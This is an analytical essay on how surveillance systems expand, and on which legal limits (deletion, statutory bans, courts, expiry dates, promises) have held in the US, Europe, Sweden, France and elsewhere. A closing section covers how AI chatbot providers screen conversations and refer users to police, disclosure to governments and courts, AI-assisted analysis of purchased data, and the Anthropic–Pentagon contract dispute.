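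Timing is a greater problem, because most of these studies lasted between a few months and two years, and habituation may take much longer. They also measured attitudes during an emergency, when fear, trust in government and the monitoring itself were all changing. A cleaner experiment would tell a random half of respondents that a monitoring programme already exists, then ask everyone about a further one. The survey on federal contracts that Volokh cited did not ask about a further measure.

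In the evidence so far, accepting one good use of monitoring did not reliably make people more willing to accept surveillance by police or security agencies, and in the United States it may have coincided with less willingness. This counts against the broad version of the claim that people grow used to monitoring. A narrower version, that people become more open to other uses with a similar aim, has some support from the American health results but little from Germany.

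### Why monitoring can outlast approval

Monitoring can spread without public approval because those who extend it seldom have to ask for that approval. Police in Singapore and Western Australia used powers they already had. The legislature has to act to remove such a power, and voters who dislike it usually care more about other issues when they vote.

Party loyalty may also weaken opposition to surveillance. If Republicans and Democrats both object most when the other party holds the presidency, each will most want to limit surveillance when it is least able to do so. This is only a possibility, because Goetzen and colleagues have data from just one change of president, and the data show the effect mainly among Republicans.

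People can seem to approve of monitoring when they are only resigned to it. Goetzen and colleagues cite research by Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable on the public response to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. The research suggests that people put up with surveillance because they feel they know too little about it and can't control it. They would tell a pollster they disapprove, but they are unlikely to campaign or change how they use their phones.

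Resignation alone may also weaken legal protection. The American test from *Katz* depends partly on whether a person expects privacy, and people can expect to be watched and still resent it. The argument about privacy nicks therefore holds if people stop expecting to walk down a street unrecorded, even if they dislike doorbell cameras. Surveys about whether monitoring is acceptable don't measure that expectation.

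Disapproval still has some effect when people learn about a specific programme. In the months after Snowden's leaks, more than half of the Americans in one survey disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data to fight terrorism. Two years later Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, though it left Section 702 in place.

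## Comparative evidence: which limits held and which systems were closed

The American phone records programme is one of the few large monitoring systems that a legislature, government or court has shut down. Such cases help correct the impression left by the famous failures, and they show who can end a system and whether its work then continues elsewhere. They are a biased sample, though, because a public fight over a system is easier to find than a quiet closure.

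### Four systems that ended

Of the systems that were closed, Britain's National Identity Register was closed most completely. A Labour government created it under a 2006 law to hold the fingerprints and personal details of everyone with an identity card, and presented it as a defence against terrorism, identity fraud and illegal working. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats opposed it as expensive and intrusive. They formed a coalition in May 2010 and repealed the law before the end of the year. In February 2011 a minister fed hard drives from the register into an industrial shredder.

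Only about 15,000 people had cards by then, so few public bodies depended on the register. The government kept its separate biometric permits for foreign residents, and the passport office kept its own records. Destroying the register removed the records it held, but did not stop another Labour government from announcing a national digital identity scheme in September 2025.

In 2002 the Pentagon began Total Information Awareness, a research programme to find terrorists by searching for patterns in records of purchases, travel and communications. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon led the opposition, arguing that it would search the records of innocent Americans. In September 2003 Congress cut off the programme's funding and closed the office that ran it. A classified annex to the spending law allowed some of the research to continue for foreign intelligence, and several projects moved, under new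 names, to a research group linked to the National Security Agency (NSA).

The European Union adopted its Data Retention Directive in 2006, after the Madrid and London bombings. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In April 2014 the EU's highest court declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges objected that it covered practically everyone, including people with no apparent link to serious crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records.

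Data retention continued after that ruling because police across Europe were using the records and national laws still required companies to keep them. Britain passed a replacement law within days of introducing it in July 2014. In Sweden, the phone company Tele2 stopped storing the data and the regulator ordered it to resume. Tele2 sued, and in 2016 the EU court ruled that countries could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. The court relaxed its position in 2020, when it allowed general retention for a limited time against a serious threat to national security and allowed countries to keep internet addresses to fight serious crime. In 2024 it let a French agency use such addresses to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement.

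The NSA's bulk phone records programme ended because it had a poor record, a court ruled against it, and the law behind it had an expiry date. In January 2014 a government privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. The provision the government had relied on expired a few weeks later, and Congress restored it only with a ban on bulk collection.

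Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those connected with a suspect. In 2018 the agency deleted everything it had obtained this way since 2015, because companies had sent it records it had no right to hold. It stopped using the system soon afterward, before the law lapsed in 2020. The agencies could still request records in individual cases under other powers.

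These four systems had different opponents, but what happened to each afterwards seems to depend mostly on how much officials still wanted its work done. Few officials relied on the identity register, and the NSA decided the second phone records system was not worth the trouble. European police did want retained data, and intelligence researchers wanted the tools from Total Information Awareness, so both partly survived. Four cases suggest this explanation but are too few to establish it.

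### How Sweden loosened its limits

Sweden did not close any systems, but Naarttijärvi's account in Verfassungsblog is unusually good evidence of how limits weaken, because he studied the preparatory documents for Swedish surveillance laws from 1945 to 2013. He found that in the early 1970s lawmakers first allowed preventive surveillance, which targets people not suspected of a particular crime. It applied to foreigners whom Sweden considered members of a terrorist organisation but could not deport because of the danger they would face. Police could tap their phones with a court order. The law usually covered zero to three people a year, and lawmakers said they could accept this departure from normal legal standards only because the group was so small.

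That restriction held for decades under considerable pressure. After Prime Minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to Swedish citizens but concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". Another inquiry reached a similar conclusion a year later, although it knew that terrorist attacks were still frequent and spreading to more places.

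After the attacks of September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London, the Swedish government took a different view. A 2007 law let the Security Service use preventive surveillance against terrorism and certain other crimes against national security. The government cited the 1970s law to argue that this was nothing new, which Naarttijärvi says took "some very skillful cherry-picking".

A further law in 2012 gave law enforcement agencies access to past communications records, including where a phone had been. They did not need to suspect anyone in particular. The information only had to be of "particular importance" for preventing or detecting crimes that could carry a prison sentence of two years or more. The agencies approved their own requests. The government justified this partly by the need for speed, and partly by arguing that courts were less suited to weighing privacy in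 intelligence work than in criminal cases.

The 1970s law was clearly a precedent for the later ones, but it probably did not cause them. It led to nothing wider for more than thirty years, and many other Western countries expanded surveillance after 2001 without any such precedent. It mattered because it made the 2007 proposal look ordinary when the government already wanted it. This is close to Volokh's point that people treat the existence of a law as evidence that it is acceptable.

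#### Rules that got in the way

The 2007 law required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit one of the listed crimes. An evaluation found this standard hard to meet. Evidence about a future crime is scarce, and where investigators had it, they could usually open an ordinary criminal investigation into the preparations. In 2015 lawmakers changed the test to a "significant risk". They set an even lower threshold for people who belonged to or supported an organisation that posed such a risk, although in 2007 the government had presented the focus on individuals as a safeguard.

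Limits on signals intelligence weakened in a similar way. In 2008 Sweden let its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, collect communications from fibre optic cables that cross the border. After a fierce public reaction, the government promised to keep this work clearly separate from policing. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but could not tell the FRA what to look for.

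In 2013 the Security Service and a national police department gained the power to direct the FRA's collection. To compensate, lawmakers barred them from receiving intelligence on matters already under criminal investigation. This meant that if the FRA's reports about a planned attack led police to open an investigation, the FRA had to stop reporting to them on it. In 2019 lawmakers replaced the bar with a rule that police may not use the intelligence in criminal investigations and should not normally give it to the investigators.

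The 2019 change was made for a good reason, since few people would want an agency to stop reporting just as a terrorist plot became credible. But it removed the safeguard the public had received in exchange for the 2013 expansion, which had itself removed part of the protection given in 2008. Safeguard rollbacks like this are hard to oppose because someone who judged each amendment separately could support all of them and still end up with an arrangement the government had ruled out at the start.

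These changes fall along Naarttijärvi's three axes of scope, depth and safeguards. Scope grew when preventive surveillance spread from a few foreigners to anyone who met the new tests. Depth grew with mobile phones, while lawmakers kept repeating, almost word for word, an old assessment that communications records were much less sensitive than the content of calls. The amendments of 2015 and 2019 weakened safeguards.

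Sweden strengthened one safeguard in 2019, after the EU court's ruling in the Tele2 case, by moving approval for access to communications records from the agencies themselves to prosecutors. Naarttijärvi doubts that prosecutors are independent enough to satisfy the ruling. Still, he considers European courts the main limit on government ambitions so far. He adds that the courts usually examine the safeguards around surveillance instead of placing outright limits on it, which makes a later rollback of those safeguards more serious.

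### An expiry date that did not stop collection

Section 702, the American power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, has had an expiry date since Congress created it in 2008. The 2024 renewal ran out in April 2026, and Congress first extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House of Representatives passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements for searches related to Americans, but it did not require a warrant. To win over some Republicans, House leaders had also combined it with a ban on a central bank digital currency, which made the bill very hard to pass in the Senate.

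The next day both chambers agreed to another 45 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Wyden, who still sits in the Senate, used the deadline to get a promise from the leaders of the intelligence committee. He dropped his objection after they agreed to ask the administration to declassify a surveillance court ruling of 17 March. The court had found possible deficiencies in tools that agencies use to filter the collected data. Wyden expected the ruling to be public within 15 days. It was still secret in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

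In June an unrelated dispute blocked another extension of Section 702. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support the extension until Trump withdrew the choice, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June.

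Collection continued anyway. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, explains why:

1. The surveillance court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, and it had reportedly done so in March.
2. The 2008 law provides that any order or authorisation already in force continues until its own end date.
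3. The government's instructions to phone and internet companies also remain binding, and the companies keep their protection from lawsuits.

Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law expired. Something similar happened in 2008, when a temporary predecessor to Section 702 expired and the surveillance court ruled that earlier instructions to companies were still enforceable.

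If Congress has not acted by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or works for one. It could hardly do that for the roughly 350,000 people it targeted in 2025, so most of the programme would end. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The work could then continue on a different legal basis, as happened with Total Information Awareness.

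By early December Congress had not restored the law, although the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA had asked it to in November. Supporters in both parties hoped to act before newly elected Democratic majorities took over, possibly by adding an extension to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*) expected those majorities to reform the programme. EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to renewing the law through the defence bill without a proper debate and vote. Wyden told Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

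So far the expiry date has changed bargaining in Congress more than it has changed the surveillance. It repeatedly forced supporters to seek votes, and it gave opponents of warrantless searches a chance to demand changes they could not have won by proposing their own bill. But a deadline does not guarantee that lawmakers will discuss whether the power works. The final lapse followed an argument about an appointment, and Congress could just as easily settle the matter in a military spending bill.

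The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and officials credit it with helping to locate the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. They regard a warrant requirement for Americans' messages as legally unnecessary and too cumbersome. Critics point out that FBI analysts improperly searched the data for information about racial justice protests and political figures. Congress could address this by requiring such a warrant, which would leave the foreign collection in place.

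### France's temporary video experiment

France wrote an expiry date into its law on automated video analysis and then moved the date twice. The software examines live pictures from existing cameras and alerts an operator to certain events. A law of May 2023 allowed its use at large sports and cultural events, with the 2024 Paris Olympics in mind, as an experiment due to end on 31 March 2025.

*Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (Sénat, 2025) sets out the legal limits on the experiment. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and crowd movements. The law banned face recognition and any link to other databases of personal data. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for at most a month at a time. After inspections, the French data protection authority found that operators kept to the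 permitted uses.

The experiment may have tightened the rules, although it looks like only an expansion to someone who starts the story in 2023. According to the Senate's review, transport companies and local councils had already been using such software, and the law gave a framework to practices whose legality had been uncertain.

Police, transport companies and the city of Cannes used the software 47 times, with about 800 cameras in some 70 places. It was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and overcrowding, but very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to one intervention by Paris police and seven by the national railway. The total cost was about €0.9 million, or more than €100,000 per intervention. The Senate's reviewers warned against judging the software by interventions alone, because an alert can help an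 operator rule out a danger. The software also had less to add during the Olympics because so many officers were on the streets.

The reviewers concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, and recommended a longer experiment. This was reasonable after a short trial. But nobody had decided in advance how good the results needed to be, so weak results became a reason to continue, and the experiment could be extended for as long as they remained inconclusive.

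A first attempt to extend it failed in April 2025, when the Constitutional Council struck the extension from a transport law because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put it in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which the Senate finally adopted in February 2026 (Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026)). The new end date was 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. Riotton (2025) noted the mismatch in *Document faisant état de l’avancement des travaux*, a review for the National Assembly, and explained that the constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited time. In a National Assembly committee, a supporter of the renewal defended the 2027 date by arguing that an experiment should not drag on.

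A few months later the government proposed extending the experiment by another three years in a wider public order law known as RIPOST. In June a committee deleted the extension by adopting *Amendement n°CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026), from two opposition members. In July the government used *Amendement n°907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) to restore the extension, which runs to the end of 2030. The experiment can now cover political events such as international summits, and buildings or public places that the interior minister lists. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), an authorisation for such places can last three months and be renewed without limit while the threat persists. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law in August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026).

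La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, calls this a strategy of small steps that prevents a real public debate. The government replied in its amendment that the purpose, preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, was strictly unchanged. It also said that testing in more varied settings, as the Senate's reviewers had advised, would produce better evidence.

Both descriptions are accurate. In Naarttijärvi's terms, the purpose stayed the same while the scope grew and a safeguard weakened. But this happened openly. Opponents won a committee vote, and the government had to reverse it in public. The amendment also kept the ban on face recognition. This ban is probably the limit to watch, because without it the same cameras could identify people as well as detect events.

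### Which limits fared best

The table ranks six kinds of limit from strongest to weakest, using these cases and the ones from the pandemic and health services.

| Limit | How it fared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design under which the data never exists | No known reuse of a central contact list from the decentralised tracing apps, which had none | Nobody can consult the data, however good the reason |
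| Deletion | Held for Britain's identity register and almost all of Singapore's tracing data | Loss of evidence and research material |
| Statutory ban on other uses | No known police use of Australia's COVIDSafe data; German police broke a ban; Sweden loosened several limits | Blocks some valuable uses too |
| Independent authorisation | EU court forced changes in Sweden; US surveillance court approved bulk phone records for years | Delay and extra work in each case |
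| Expiry date | France extended twice; Section 702 expired but collection continued | Uncertainty, and bargaining over unrelated matters |
| Promise | Failed in Singapore, Western Australia and US Medicaid | Lost trust when officials break it |

Design and deletion come first because they do not depend on how later officials behave. A new government can start collecting data again, but it can't recover what was deleted or never collected. The greatest drawback of both limits is that the data is also missing when it would help people. Health authorities that chose decentralised contact tracing could not call exposed people, and police in a country that keeps no internet records may have no other lead in a child abuse case. The EU court accepted the argument about police leads when it made its exception for IP addresses.

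The three limits in the middle rank close together, and one or two more cases could change their order. They also depend on each other, since a court needs a clear law to enforce and an expiry date is more useful if an independent body has gathered evidence by then. Statutory bans rank slightly ahead because even a ban that has been violated, as in Germany, can force officials to admit wrongdoing. The American surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, which may help to explain why its judges approved the bulk collection of phone records for so long. An expiry date ranks lower because it does not restrict how officials use a system until then.

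Promises are easy to make and may be enough when little is at stake. Of the limits compared here, they held least well because older general powers overrode them.

Strict limits have greater drawbacks when the monitoring is more effective. If the privacy board was right, the United States lost little by giving up bulk phone records. It would probably lose far more by giving up Section 702, so a warrant rule for Americans' messages is easier to defend than ending the program. For an unproven system such as France's video analysis, lawmakers could set a performance standard in advance and let the legal authority expire if the software doesn't meet it.

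The ranking rests on about a dozen systems, most of them in wealthy democracies with independent courts, and many had several limits at once. Deletion may look more effective than it is, because neither Britain nor Singapore had much further use for the data it destroyed. Britain's new government opposed the register, and Singapore's epidemic was over. Europe's communications records are a harder test, because police still wanted them after the court annulled the directive in 2014, and several governments found ways to keep companies storing them.

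## AI in use: chatbot logs and automated analysis of stored data

The surest way to prevent data from being reused is never to collect it, but a chatbot has to read a question to answer it. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and the provider usually stores these conversations so that users can return to them. AI also makes other stored records easier to exploit, because a language model can read far more messages and reports than an agency could pay people to read.

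### How a provider screens conversations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both scan conversations for signs of violence and abuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Software checks what users write and upload. Some of it sorts text into categories, some uses a language model to reason about the conversation, and some matches hashes of known images.
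2. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, with advice from mental health experts on the difficult ones.
4. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Users can appeal against a ban, but that is little help to someone whose conversation is already with the police.

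OpenAI treats self-harm differently. ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a helpline, and in 2025 the company said it did not automatically refer these cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if software and reviewers detect acute distress, but they can't read the conversations.

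In November 2026, OpenAI added a milder step for users who seem to be looking for child abuse material. They see a warning and lose access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, and the company deletes the conversation. Repeated attempts can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities.

Anthropic has published less about its process. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, lets it share personal data with police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The policy doesn't require the danger to be imminent. Anthropic is stricter when police request data, and demands a warrant or other legal process unless an emergency may cause imminent physical harm or death.

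### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. They decided that the account did not meet the company's standard of an imminent threat.

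Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would now report such messages. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

OpenAI's publicly stated threshold for referring users to the police loosened over the same period. When the company first disclosed the referrals in 2025, it wrote that it "may" refer a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Noor Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, found the sentence in the middle of a long post about mental health, and many users were furious. By April 2026, OpenAI had replaced "may refer" with "notify" and "serious physical harm" with "harm". It also said that its criteria were flexible enough to cover a user who had not mentioned a target, a means or a time.

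Reviewers follow internal rules rather than blog posts, so the practice may have changed less than the wording did. The change is still close to a safeguard rollback, though OpenAI made it publicly and for a reason most people would accept.

AI companies face pressure from families and prosecutors to report more. Families have sued OpenAI for failing to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In an earlier lawsuit, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025 alleged that the company's software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm and that nobody had intervened. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. On 3 December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging them to do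 more to stop people from using their products to plan gun violence, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

This pressure mostly pushes companies towards reporting. A company that misses a killer faces lawsuits and a public apology, while someone it wrongly reports is unlikely to have the money or the wish to make the case known. According to Givens, politicians face the same imbalance when they consider repealing an anti-terrorism law. Screening also creates a record that lawyers can use. Without screening, OpenAI's critics could not say that the company knew about Van Rootselaar.

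### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say how many referrals led to an arrest, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

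As evidence, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his conditional release on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His custody must therefore have begun around 20 June, so OpenAI made the referral before the quarter it was describing.

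If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could help him, because a remark about killing someone reads differently if it answers a question about a film script, or they could strengthen the case against him.

Anthropic's known cases are no easier to judge. In August a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him. In late September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and, the next day, that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a review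 team read them and Anthropic reported her. She was arrested and charged with a felony. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

Most people would want somebody to check on both. But Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has not published who decides whether to report a user, how fast, or by what threshold. The man in San Francisco wrote his message on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police on Tuesday morning. If the reviewers thought an attack was near, four days was a long time. If they didn't, they were applying a lower standard than imminence, which the privacy policy allows.

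#### Why false alarms are hard to avoid

Very few users are planning an attack, so even accurate screening flags mostly innocent people. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. Software identifies 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Reviewers then recognise all 90 real threats and dismiss 99% of the false ones. They would still report about 100 innocent people along with the 90 dangerous ones.

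OpenAI made about 200 referrals in three months, which suggests that its reviewers dismiss nearly everything they review. This protects innocent users but makes another missed case more likely. Bans are far more common than referrals and are a poor measure of violence. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency hub, but that total includes bans for breaking any of its rules, such as those on which countries it serves.

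The best error figures are for images. OpenAI estimated that its newest software for detecting child abuse pictures would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged picture would then be nearly twice as likely to show abuse. At one outside company that tried the software, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If OpenAI's estimate is right, the existing tool has been sending reviewers many innocent people's pictures that they had no need to see, and the new software would send fewer.

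No company has published comparable figures for threats. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates or outcomes. The most useful numbers would be how many referrals police considered credible and how many people they cleared.

### Warrants and lawsuits

Investigators can also ask for chatbot conversations. In 2025, US agents looking for the administrator of a child abuse site obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data after the suspect described some prompts to an undercover agent. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US authorities the content of a conversation, and a subpoena or court order for details such as a name. It tells the user first unless the law forbids this or there is a good reason not to, such as danger to someone. It may disclose data without legal process in an emergency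 involving a danger of death or serious injury.

Figures from OpenAI's report on the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page show how quickly government requests are growing.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Conversations and other content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
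| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for content almost doubled in six months, though they are still rare for such a popular product. OpenAI granted only one of the ten emergency requests police made in 2025.

OpenAI made more referrals to police in three months of 2026 than the 146 requests for content it had received in the previous six months. Police who want to read a conversation need a judge's approval, unless OpenAI chooses to send it to them. The warrant rule therefore no longer covers what may be the most common way conversations reach the police.

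#### The copyright case

Private parties can get access to conversations too. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

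In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search for the relevant ones. The judge held that the rest mattered too, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on what people mostly use ChatGPT for. She thought the size of the sample, the removal of names and a court order restricting who could read the conversations protected users' privacy sufficiently. A district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

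The publishers had a fair argument, since a defendant should not be allowed to destroy evidence or choose which parts its opponents see. But the users were not parties to the lawsuit, and some had pressed "delete" believing that it would work. Deletion worked in Britain and Singapore, but a company's deletion policy is a weaker protection because a court can suspend it. The preservation order did not affect business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

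### Reading records that people could not

Removing names may also protect people less than it did a few years ago. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites research in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews that researchers had stripped of identifying details. Older software linked records that shared exact information, such as a phone number, whereas a language model can recognise someone from what they write about and how they write. The texters whose conversations Crisis Text Line shared with Loris faced a smaller risk of being identified in 2018 than they would today.

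This matters most for data that governments buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records. In June 2026 it extended the rule to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. American agencies argue that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, and that they may buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant. Brokers get much of this data from phone apps.

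A Muslim prayer app needs a phone's location to work out prayer times and the direction of Mecca. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from one such app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up.

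Agencies have used software to combine purchased records for years. Language models can also work directly on reports, transcripts and posts that someone previously had to sort into categories, and they can search for people by characteristics that aren't stated in any record. Studies have found that the models can infer political views from text that doesn't mention politics, so an analyst could ask one who in a dataset is likely to join a protest.

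During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Software can now do much of that work, so people lose the protection that Hartzog and his co-authors saw in the cost of labour. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* predicts that people will censor themselves as a result, and that unpopular ideas will be less likely to become accepted. The essay supports this forecast about decades of social change more with argument than with evidence.

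Just Security's article documents the purchases and the capabilities of the models, but it cites no case in which the Pentagon has used a language model to pick out Americans by their opinions. Its author works with the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter limits on surveillance. The models are also unreliable. In one study, five of them overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20% and 60%. An analyst has reason to trust them too much if he or she expects more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one.

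The same tools could help find a foreign spy or a trafficking ring. If software reads the records first, fewer people may see the irrelevant ones. Whether this protects anyone depends on rules about what analysts may search for. A 2024 framework for purchased data leaves each agency to judge how sensitive its datasets are. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced President Biden's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for privacy law but gives no details.

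### Border tools used inland

Immigration enforcement is a clearer case of tools being used on new people. *Mission Creep* (Hubbard, 2026) cites footage obtained by 404 Media of ICE officers using face recognition to check the citizenship of teenagers who had no identity documents. The officers' app, Mobile Fortify, draws on more than 200 million images held by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the State Department. Some of these agencies collected their images to check travellers and issue visas.

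ICE officers in Minneapolis can now scan people before knowing whether immigration law applies to them, so citizens end up in the search. The officers' presence in the city is not in itself a sign of repurposing, because ICE has always worked throughout the country. The agency has also bought systems for tracking phones and monitoring social media in Minnesota. Their makers market these systems for use at protests, but ICE hasn't disclosed whom it targets with them.

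ICE has tools that could monitor a protest, and it has used face recognition on people who may be citizens. Hubbard, who works for the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, concludes that ICE now has broad latitude to spy on all Americans. That goes further than the purchases and scans support, because a company's marketing doesn't establish what its customer did. Homeland Security says the tools improve efficiency and protect national security. Outsiders could test that claim if the department reported how many citizens its officers scan and how often a match is wrong.

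### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can try to limit by contract how customers use it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military put Claude on its classified systems. The terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later asked to replace these restrictions with permission for any lawful use. Anthropic refused, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.

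The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the restriction was unnecessary because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei replied that the law lets the government buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". They disagreed about what counts as surveillance. If buying data doesn't count, the Pentagon can do what Amodei feared without violating the law and policy its technology officer cited.

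The government also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove the officials who direct the military but not a supplier's executives. A commander also has reason to worry about depending on a tool whose maker might restrict it. Those concerns would justify choosing another supplier, but it is harder to see why they justify a designation that also affects Anthropic's dealings with other companies.

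Courts have reached conflicting results, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use as a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

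On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. It also argued that officials did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

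Anthropic kept its terms, but that did little to limit the Pentagon. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". A contract restricts only one company's product, so a buyer can avoid the restrictions by using another supplier. The designation also makes the next company less likely to insist on similar terms. None of this shows that the Pentagon used Claude to monitor Americans, or planned to.

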